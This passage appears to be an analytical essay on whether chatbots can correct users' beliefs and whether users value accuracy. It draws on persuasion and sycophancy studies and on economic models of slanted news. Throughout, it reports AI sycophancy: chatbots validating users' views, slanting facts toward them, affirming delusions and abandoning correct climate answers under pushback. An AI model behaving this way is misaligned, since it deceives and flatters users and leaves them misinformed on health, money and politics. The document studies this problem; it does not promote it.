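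People who read Wikipedia averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), and those who read the plain summaries averaged 3.57. The difference is small, and the researchers picked obscure events because they expected the effect to disappear on subjects people already had firm opinions about. But the plain summaries came from a neutral request, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that the chatbot was taking a side.

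The summaries with a liberal slant moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, while those with a conservative slant mainly moved conservatives. Liberals presumably had the most room to move in a conservative direction, so a lack of room can't explain why they didn't. They may have resisted an unwelcome slant, or the conservative summaries may have been less persuasive to anyone who didn't share their assumptions. The liberal summaries did move conservatives, so the experiment doesn't show that people generally resist a slant against their own side.

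### Facts and values

Atamer and colleagues used personal dilemmas with no right answer, whereas a conspiracy theory is either true or false. People might accept correction about facts but not about what they should do or value.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, then showed them an AI's response to each and asked again. On a 100-point scale, people moved 15.4 points towards the AI's position on factual claims and 10.9 points on opinions. They were also more likely to switch sides on factual claims, even after the researchers adjusted for how sure participants had been beforehand.

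So the type of question matters, but people still moved considerably toward the AI on opinions. The share of cases in which they sided with it rose from 50% to 65%, almost as large a gain as the rise from 63% to 80% on facts. Some of the difference may also arise because a short reply can settle which city hosted the 2016 Olympics for someone who is unsure, while a comment on whether a policy is fair only adds to the considerations a person already has. The AI was also always right about the facts, although nobody told participants this.

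Strong beliefs changed less than weak ones for both kinds of question, as they should if people weigh new evidence against what they already know. This could explain part of the contrast with personal dilemmas, since people may have thought about their own lives for much longer than about a factual claim from a quiz.

Participants misunderstood which side the AI was on about a tenth of the time, which may explain some cases where they seemed to defy it. Wu and colleagues found that people moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of cases, but away from the position they thought it had taken in 12.2%. People moved towards the AI most when it stated its view plainly, without either hedging or insisting that it was certainly right.

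On moral questions, a less agreeable chatbot may affect how people think more than what they decide. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (2026), 31 people discussed three moral dilemmas with an AI. Sycophantic replies made them more confident and less open-minded. Neutral replies felt uncomfortable at first but led to more flexible thinking. The study is very small, and a neutral reply isn't the same as disagreement. Still, the results suggest that a confidence rating could miss some of the benefit of a chatbot that doesn't take the user's side.

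### Does it take a long conversation?

Another possible explanation is that people can easily dismiss a single objection but eventually run out of replies when a chatbot keeps answering. The second *Just the Facts* experiment is the best test of this because the researchers randomly assigned people to either one message or a full conversation. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to slightly over 100%, so conversation may add something, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it.

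That message still answered the reasons each person had given, and it contained evidence. The shorter replies in the first experiment contained about a third fewer factual claims than the standard ones and worked at least as well. The effect of a brief reply probably depends more on its content than on its length. A chatbot that only says it would have chosen differently gives the user little reason to reconsider.

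A conversation also gives people a chance to argue back, which may strengthen their original view. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People argued less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and it persuaded them more. They saw an AI as harder to persuade, so arguing with it seemed less worthwhile. People argued more, and the AI lost some of its advantage, when the researchers told them it could be persuaded or asked them to try to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't reply to.

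Tomaino's explanation is that arguing makes people think of more reasons for their own side. This may happen to users who practise for a debate with a chatbot. But people in the *Just the Facts* experiment whose conversation was presented as a debate changed their minds as much as the other participants, so arguing with a chatbot doesn't reliably keep people from changing their minds when the chatbot has strong evidence.

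### Does the chatbot have to seem neutral?

Politicians and business leaders increasingly accuse chatbots of political bias, which could make people less willing to accept correction from them. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example, that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, then argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

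Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. In a stronger version, Republicans also read that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had donated to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had donated $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Others received a general warning that AI can be biased, or no warning.

Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who abandoned the belief entirely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one. The general warning had no detectable effect.

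The transcripts may partly explain this. According to another AI model that compared them in pairs, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more but weren't noticeably more dismissive. They seem to have treated the chatbot as an opponent rather than ignoring it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best, but a warning about bias is also a good reason to scrutinize a chatbot's arguments more closely. The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not a person's mistaken belief matched their party's usual position, which looks more like resistance to an opponent than a careful allowance for bias. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left. If ChatGPT then argues against rent control, its argument should seem more credible, because a left-leaning chatbot would be expected to favor rent control. The evidence isn't conclusive,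 since these comparisons divide the sample into smaller groups, and some people may have decided that a biased chatbot was unreliable about everything.

Being a machine, as opposed to being politically neutral, seems to matter less. *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* reports four experiments with 2,061 people, who saw opposing messages as less biased when these came from an AI and were more receptive to them. But other researchers changed the label and found little effect:

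- Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that messages about policy moved people's views by nearly 10 points, with no significant difference between those labelled as written by an AI and those labelled as written by a person.
- In research described in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, people became less certain of false beliefs whether they thought they were talking to an AI, a human expert or an ordinary person.
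- PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers an experiment in which the debunking conversations worked whether or not people knew that their partner was an AI.

In the *Just the Facts* experiments, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't significantly weaken its effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict the warning experiment, because knowing that someone wants to persuade you is different from thinking that they belong to the other side. The first *Just the Facts* experiment was also too small to detect a 28% reduction, which would have been about 3 points. People told this changed their beliefs by 1.8 points less than the others, so it's quite possible that telling them modestly weakened the AI's effect.

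When Costello and colleagues combined the 2024 experiments with their new one, they also found that the debunking effect was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. It was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. Trust was not assigned at random, so something else about people who trust AI could explain the difference. But together with the warning experiment, this suggests that people listen more to a chatbot they consider fair, and that good evidence can still persuade many people who don't consider it fair.

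### Users who can leave

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to whatever chatbot the researchers gave them, and most were paid. An ordinary user can close the window as soon as a chatbot says something annoying. None of the experiments tested how much this difference matters, so it could explain much of the gap between changing people's minds in a study and in everyday life.

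People may be more likely to leave a conversation when the chatbot argues with them. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1% of people dropped out after starting such a conversation, compared with 2.4% of those who discussed something else and 0.8% of those who received a single message. This dropout was too small to affect the results much. Even if everyone who left had kept exactly the same belief, the average effect would have fallen only from about 13 points to 12.5. But paid participants have a reason to finish, so their dropout rate is weak evidence of what other people would do.

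Disagreement also seems to make people less keen to return to a chatbot. Atamer and colleagues' participants thought an AI that disagreed with them was less worth using again. Song et al. (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that people trusted a chatbot less if it always opposed them, possibly in part because it had to change its own position to keep disagreeing, which made it look inconsistent. The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions in future. In the study of partisan fact-checking bots, people mostly followed either bot's verdicts, but tended to pick the one on their own side when given a choice.

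Regular users may also be harder to persuade than the average participant. In the experiments that raised and lowered belief in conspiracy theories, people who often used AI changed their beliefs less in both directions, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how much the freedom to leave could matter. Suppose only one believer in ten would start a conversation with a debunking chatbot without being paid, and 23% of those people then changed sides, as in the second *Just the Facts* experiment. The chatbot would change the minds of only about 2% of all believers. The one in ten is a guess, and to replace it with a measurement, researchers would have to let people stop or switch to another chatbot at any time, then ask everyone, including those who left, about their beliefs.

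## Do users value accuracy in a chatbot?

If people often leave chatbots that correct them, companies have a reason to build chatbots that agree. A pessimist could set out the argument like this:

1. People keep using the chatbot that satisfies them in the moment.
2. Agreement satisfies them.
3. Accuracy features, such as citations, fact-checks and willingness to disagree, make a chatbot less agreeable or take effort to use.
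4. Users can't easily see what they gain from these features.
5. Users therefore value accuracy features too little, and companies supply too few of them.

"Too little" here means less than users would value the features if they could see how often they ended up right. Users could value them too little without preferring to be wrong. Someone who wants the truth about coffee might still settle on the chatbot that says what they expect, because they can't easily check its answers.

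### People enjoy agreement

The evidence for premise 2 is strong. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots, mostly about politics. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In one experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told it to affirm one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o in its ordinary form, and a fourth talked to it about cats and dogs. Another experiment used GPT-5 and three other topics, including abortion.

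People preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that disagreed, and chose to talk to it. The agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable one made them less so. People also thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. They were right about the disagreeable chatbot, which was instructed to challenge them, but the agreeable one's instructions were just as one-sided.

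In the last experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only affirmed or disputed what people said. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, and validation caused most of the enjoyment. So the part of a sycophantic chatbot that people enjoy is mostly separate from the part that misleads them. A company might be able to keep the encouraging tone and give facts from both sides, although people could find encouragement less pleasant when it comes with unwelcome facts.

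Jason Lee (2026), writing for the Korean site Prism Agenda, describes a similar experiment on personal advice by Braden Hall and William Hart (2026). The 438 participants each chose a relationship problem of their own and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary model had much the same effects as the validating one.

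People felt they had learned more, which counts against premise 4 because it means they noticed some benefit from being challenged. But they were still less keen to return, which makes the pessimist's conclusion more plausible for this kind of conversation. People may avoid an unpleasant conversation even when they see a benefit in it. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision, and people may write long replies to a challenging chatbot only because they are defending themselves.

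Validation may also have benefits. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic chatbots immediately gave users emotional support and helped them feel good about themselves. Someone who has had a terrible day may want this support and have no factual question to ask. But other people may come to seem like hard work in comparison, as the title suggests.

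### Do people stay with what they enjoy?

Premise 1 has weaker support because liking a chatbot for ten minutes is different from using it for a year. In the *Science* study of quarrels, people said they were more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot, but Fortune (2026) puts the difference at only 13%. Even if they acted on that intention, a gap of that size could easily matter less than which chatbot is free or already paid for by an employer.

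People also dislike flattery when it becomes obvious. Soon after OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, users and others complained about how agreeable the model had become, according to Andrew Hall's *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*. Yet the update had done well with the small group who tried it before release. Users may like each flattering answer on its own but object once they notice the pattern.

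However, people can only object to agreement that they notice. Stanford reports that participants in the study of quarrels rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective. This suggests that competition for users will discourage obvious flattery more than the subtle selection of facts that support a user's view.

### Two reasons to buy a slanted newspaper

Economists have asked a similar question about newspapers: why do slanted papers sell if readers want to know what is going on? Two well-known models explain this differently, and they imply different ways to make accurate chatbots popular.

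Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers dislike being contradicted. They also assume that readers dislike slant, because it takes effort to work out the truth from a slanted story. Suppose the facts are at some point d on a scale, the reader believes b, and the paper adds a slant s, so that it reports d + s. Leaving aside the price of the paper, the reader's displeasure is

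χs² + φ(d + s − b)²

where χ is how much the reader dislikes slant and φ is how much the reader dislikes contradiction. To find the slant that readers like best, set the derivative with respect to s to zero. This gives 2χs + 2φ(d + s − b) = 0, and therefore

s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d).

So the reader's favourite slant is a fixed share of the gap between belief and fact. Suppose a woman rates the harm from coffee at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the evidence supports a rating of 2. If she dislikes slant twice as much as contradiction (χ = 2, φ = 1), her favourite slant is a third of the gap of 6, which is 2, so she would most like an answer of 4.

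| Answer | Displeasure from slant | Displeasure from contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the facts) | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| 8 (full agreement) | 72 | 0 | 72 |

She likes a slightly slanted answer best, then the plain facts, then complete agreement. If she disliked contradiction more than slant, she would prefer complete agreement to the facts. The model applies even if she doesn't know the facts about coffee. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that readers get a general sense over time of how much they enjoy a newspaper, and use that to decide whether to buy it.

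Competition doesn't remove slant in this model. If all readers share a belief, two newspapers slant their news exactly as much as one would, and only the price falls. If readers disagree, the two papers move to opposite sides, and each slants its news towards a position more extreme than that of its most extreme reader, because papers that differ more can charge more. But someone who reads both can recover the facts that each left out.

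Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can give every user a different answer. If we extend the model to chatbots, each user becomes a separate market with a single belief, and rival companies would all slant their answers towards that belief. They wouldn't need to take a more extreme position to stand out. Asking two chatbots would help less than reading two newspapers does, because both chatbots could adapt to the same person. The user would do better to compare answers with a friend who disagrees with her.

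### Wanting the truth and judging it by what you believe

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2006) assume instead that readers want only the truth but have to judge which sources are good at finding it. As Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains, people's prior beliefs affect how they judge a report's quality. A company that wants a reputation for accuracy may then hesitate to publish evidence that its customers will find implausible, even if the company believes it.

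Suppose a man thinks there is an 80% chance that his daily coffee is harmless. He also thinks his new chatbot is equally likely to be always right or to be guessing at random. In 100 such cases, he would expect the chatbot to be always right in 50, answering "harmless" 40 times and "harmful" 10 times. He would expect it to be guessing in the other 50, giving each answer 25 times. He should therefore think there is a 62% chance that his chatbot is always right if it answers "harmless" (40 out of 65), but only a 29% chance if it answers "harmful" (10 out of 35).

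If the coffee really is harming him, an excellent chatbot will damage its reputation by telling him so, even though he isn't hoping to hear that the coffee is harmless and his reasoning is sound.

What changes this is feedback, which here means finding out later who was right. If he learns that the coffee was harming him and the chatbot had warned him, he should think it 67% likely to be excellent. If it had told him the coffee was harmless, he should conclude that it is useless. A company that cared only about its reputation with him would then do better to tell the truth if he had more than about a one in three chance of finding out. (This assumes he doesn't suspect the chatbot of telling people what they expect to hear.)

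Feedback matters much less in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, because a reader who enjoys agreement will still enjoy it after learning the facts. Publishing each chatbot's error rate should therefore win more users for accurate chatbots if Gentzkow and Shapiro are right about people than if Mullainathan and Shleifer are.

Both models predict that people will pick a source on their own side, so choices like the ones people made with the partisan fact-checking bots can't easily show which model is right. To tell the models apart, researchers need to show people that a source is slanted and see whether they still want it.

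### A newsletter with a known slant

Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, ran experiments with over 7,000 US voters. In the main experiments, they told about 5,000 people what the Congressional Budget Office, a nonpartisan government agency, had found about a bill, and then how the *Boston Herald* had covered it. For example, the agency estimated that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty but reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs. The *Herald* had published one article that gave both figures and another that gave only the job losses.

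A second experiment used two *Herald* articles on a Republican healthcare plan, one of which left out a figure that favoured the plan. The researchers chose the *Herald* partly because few people had strong opinions about it. They told some participants about the balanced article and others about the one-sided one, then offered everyone a free weekly newsletter of the newspaper's top economic stories. Those who signed up received it for a month.

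The table compares people who learned about one-sided coverage with those who learned about balanced coverage. Perceived accuracy is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings usually vary.

| Voters | Direction of the slant | Change in perceived accuracy | Sign-ups after balanced coverage | Change in sign-ups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Against their side | −0.90 | 18.1% | −8.6 |
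| Biden | Towards their side | −0.72 | 18.9% | −2.6 |
| Trump | Against their side | −0.54 | 19.1% | −5.2 |
| Trump | Towards their side | −0.17 | 16.2% | +0.5 |

Sign-ups clearly fell when the newsletter was slanted against people's own side, but slant towards their side neither raised nor lowered sign-ups by a statistically significant amount. If people only wanted confirmation, slant towards their side should have raised sign-ups, and if they only wanted accuracy, sign-ups should have fallen in proportion to how inaccurate they thought the newsletter was.

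A rough check suggests that most of the evidence for a taste for confirmation comes from Biden voters. Slant towards their side reduced perceived accuracy four-fifths as much as slant against it. If only accuracy mattered, their sign-ups should have fallen by about 6.9 points, but they fell by 2.6, and the data make a fall of more than 6.4 unlikely. Trump voters thought the newsletter slanted their way was only slightly less accurate. The same reasoning predicts that their sign-ups would fall by 1.6 points. They rose by 0.5, but the difference is well within the margin of error, so Trump voters might have behaved as Gentzkow and Shapiro suppose.

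Chopra and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much each motive mattered. Accuracy received 41% of the weight and confirmation 59%, with a margin of error of about 22 points, so the experiments show that both motives matter but not which matters more. In an unplanned analysis, Biden voters without a college degree seemed to care almost entirely about confirmation, while those with a degree gave the two motives more equal weight.

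It is encouraging that people gave accuracy substantial weight. Most gain little in practice from being right about the minimum wage, so we might have expected them to treat political news as entertainment. But more than four in five turned down even the balanced newsletter, which was free.

### Does fact-checking attract readers?

Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2022), in *Do people demand fact-checked news?*, offered US Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan and told some of them that its content would be fact-checked. Fact-checking made people think the newsletter was more accurate, but on average it did little to increase demand when the stories came from an outlet on their own side.

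This average combined opposite reactions. Fact-checking increased demand among moderate Democrats and reduced it among those with strong ideological views. When the stories came from an outlet on the other political side, fact-checking increased demand among all Democrats.

People might not care about fact-checks on a source they already trust. This could explain why demand stayed the same, but not why it fell among the most ideological people. They may have expected the fact-checkers to remove stories they would have enjoyed, or suspected them of favouring the other side. Either way, a company that advertises fact-checking could lose some committed partisans who believe it makes the product more accurate.

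Democrats wanted fact-checks for a source they distrusted, which also suggests that visible checks might attract more users to a chatbot people think leans against them than to one they think is neutral. Users tend to see an agreeable chatbot as neutral, so they would have little interest in fact-checks when they need them most.

### When people prefer neutral answers

Most experiments on sycophancy compare a chatbot that agrees with one that disagrees or criticises, so they don't show whether people prefer agreement to a neutral answer. In a study of how Americans judge the political slant of AI models, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall found that Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse. But both groups liked neutral answers most, as Hall writes in *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*.

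Mullainathan and Shleifer's model can produce this ranking. Suppose a Democrat's view is 2 points to the left of a neutral answer, the facts support the neutral answer, and the Democrat again dislikes slant twice as much as contradiction. The neutral answer then causes 4 units of displeasure, an answer 2 points to the left causes 8, and an answer 2 points to the right causes 24. A researcher who offered only the two slanted answers would find a strong preference for agreement and miss that this person likes the neutral answer best. Biden voters' newsletter sign-ups followed the same order, although the gap between the balanced version and the one slanted their way could be due to chance.

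Hall suspects that people want neutral answers when they consider the question calmly, but prefer a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear during a conversation. This is plausible because judging someone else's exchange is different from having a chatbot question your own beliefs. Hall's study can't show what people would do after a month with each kind of chatbot.

Users can value balance without valuing accuracy. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies in which Shreya Dubey and colleagues tested a chatbot called Infobot. It offered eight headlines on climate change, four based on mainstream science and four that opposed climate action or called climate change a hoax. Users picked at least four and read a summary of each.

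In the first study, with 177 Americans, people who generally believed in conspiracy theories trusted Infobot more than people who didn't, and were keener to use such a tool again. But the two groups hardly differed in their beliefs about the climate, so the researchers ran another study with 58 people chosen for their views on climate conspiracies. Again, those who believed in the conspiracies trusted Infobot more.

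Every participant used the same chatbot, so the studies can't show that balance caused the trust. A conspiracy believer who is used to hearing that climate change is real might also find equal treatment unusually agreeable, because half of the headlines suited them. For someone who accepts the science, the same mix departed from the evidence. Dubey told Dolan that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimise misinformation. When nearly all the evidence supports one side, an accurate answer should favour that side, and these studies don't show how conspiracy believers would react to such an answer.

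### Citations, checks and the effort they take

Ratings are limited evidence of whether people value accuracy features. Company records would be more useful because they could show how often users open a citation, ask for a second opinion or switch on a setting that makes the chatbot more critical. Data from outside the companies give some idea of how people use these features.

Many people will ask for a fact-check when it takes only one short post, such as by tagging Grok or Perplexity on X. But they mostly check other people's claims, which is more enjoyable than checking an answer they like. Xue and colleagues found few requests for references among the ChatGPT prompts they collected, and few interviewees in the study of LGBTQIA+ politicians said they had checked ChatGPT's answers.

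Offering people balanced material doesn't guarantee that they will read it. In the first Infobot study, people who believed in conspiracy theories opened about as many mainstream articles as other participants did, but they spent significantly less time on the mainstream summaries than on the alternative ones. A company that counted only clicks would miss this difference.

People who rarely open citations may still care about accuracy. Suppose that one answer in 20 contains an error, and that opening an answer's citations takes a minute and reveals half of the errors. A user who checked every answer would spend 40 minutes for each error found. That is worthwhile for questions about the dose of a medicine but excessive for questions about the plot of a film. People may also value citations they never open because they could check them if a problem arose.

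Checking does take effort, but accuracy features conflict less with what users like than Premise 3 implies. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, people rated broad answers as no less useful than narrow ones. A broad answer takes no extra clicks and doesn't have to tell users that they are wrong. Disagreeing with users is more likely to put them off, as the experiments by Hall and Hart and by Rathje and colleagues suggest. A company that wants to improve accuracy without annoying people should probably start by changing which facts its chatbot includes.

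### When users find out that an answer was wrong

Uses of a chatbot differ in how serious a mistake would be for the user and how likely the user is to discover it. The first affects how much the user wants accuracy, and the second affects whether they can recognise it. The pessimistic argument doesn't account for these differences. The table gives a rough judgement for five common uses.

| Use | Cost of an error to the user | How the user might find out |
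|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often high | The program fails, often within minutes, though a security flaw can stay hidden |
| Investing | High | Prices change over months or years, but luck can disguise bad advice |
| Health | Sometimes very high | Symptoms may appear slowly or clear up anyway |
| Politics | Usually low, since one vote rarely decides an election | Seldom |
| Quarrels and self-image | Sometimes high | Mainly from the other person |

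The argument is weakest for code. Even a programmer who enjoys compliments will soon notice if a chatbot praises a program that doesn't work, and may switch to another chatbot.

Users come closest to preferring agreement over accuracy when they ask a chatbot about politics. Someone can hold a mistaken view of rent control for decades without losing anything by it, so they have little reason to give up the pleasure of agreement for a more accurate answer.

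Health and money are harder to classify because the user has a strong reason to want the truth but may not recognise it. A man who takes a useless supplement for a cold will probably feel better within a week and credit the chatbot that recommended it. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe this problem, and a stronger desire for accuracy doesn't solve it. People who fear for their health may also want reassurance, so they may have both reasons for choosing a slanted source.

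Personal advice can also have serious consequences. Lee cites a South Korean government survey, published in October 2026, of 1,019 people aged 15 to 79 who had used generative AI in the past month. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group (about 8% of everyone surveyed) had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show how many of them regretted the decision or had already made up their minds. A person who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice never finds out what would have happened if they had stayed.

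### Are accuracy features in short supply?

Even if users undervalue accuracy, companies might provide plenty of it, perhaps because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity or because their staff care about it. One way to test premise 5 is to check whether chatbots stick to correct answers when challenged. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report on climate information by University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. The researchers objected to correct answers from 15 AI models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection.

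A good adviser should sometimes reconsider when someone objects, but an objection with no evidence or argument behind it is little reason to abandon well-established science. Illingworth then tried similar pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only one of the three gave way. The test was small, but it suggests that some popular chatbots resist this pressure better than others.

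The UNESCO report gives no results for individual models in this experiment, so readers can't use it to choose the chatbot that best resists pressure. This supports premise 4. Without comparisons between models, a company that makes its chatbot resist pressure annoys some users and gets little credit from the rest.

Some improvements would be easy to make. Lee describes research at Georgia Tech by Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight AI models and users with delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced replies that affirmed the delusions by 73.8%, and adding a step in which the model checked its own answer increased the reduction to 77%. The study included no real patients and did not show that the instruction prevents harm. But if one instruction can make this much difference in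 simulations, technical difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason that chatbots are too agreeable.

### Defaults and settings

If a company makes users switch on an accuracy feature instead of making it the default, those who need it most may be the least likely to use it. The ideological Democrats who were put off by fact-checking would have been unlikely to turn it on. Even the people who told Leung and Urminsky that they would like a button for broader results would have to remember to press it.

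Suppose an ordinary chatbot would give 40 in every 100 users a misleadingly one-sided answer, and a more balanced version would give such an answer to 10. If 6% of users switch on the balanced version, and they are no different from anyone else, the number misled falls only from 40 to about 38. If the balanced version is the default and 20% switch it off, the number falls to 16. These figures are invented, but making the balanced version the default will usually help more people than offering it as an option, unless it drives many users away.

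Hall proposes giving people a neutral answer to a political question first and then letting them choose an openly ideological version, such as a libertarian one, from a menu. Hall has built a prototype that works this way. Because the slanted version would take an extra click, people's reluctance to make an effort would favor the neutral answer, and those who did click would know that the new version was slanted. The design would also fit the Trump administration's guidance to AI companies, which Hall quotes and which allows partisan judgments in a model's output when the user asks for them or can readily see them.

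Hall admits that nobody knows how often people would use the menu, and that seeing several perspectives side by side might frustrate them. But if few people used it, most would read the neutral answer. Deciding what counts as neutral is a bigger difficulty, since a chatbot that took the midpoint between opposing views on climate change would be no more accurate than Infobot.

Companies may also have more freedom to set accurate defaults than the newspaper models suggest. Someone who relies on a chatbot for code, spreadsheets and holiday plans would lose more by leaving than someone who cancels a newsletter over its politics, so they are less likely to leave because of one unwelcome answer about the minimum wage. This also protects a company whose political answers are slanted, because users who come for the code will rarely leave over those answers either.
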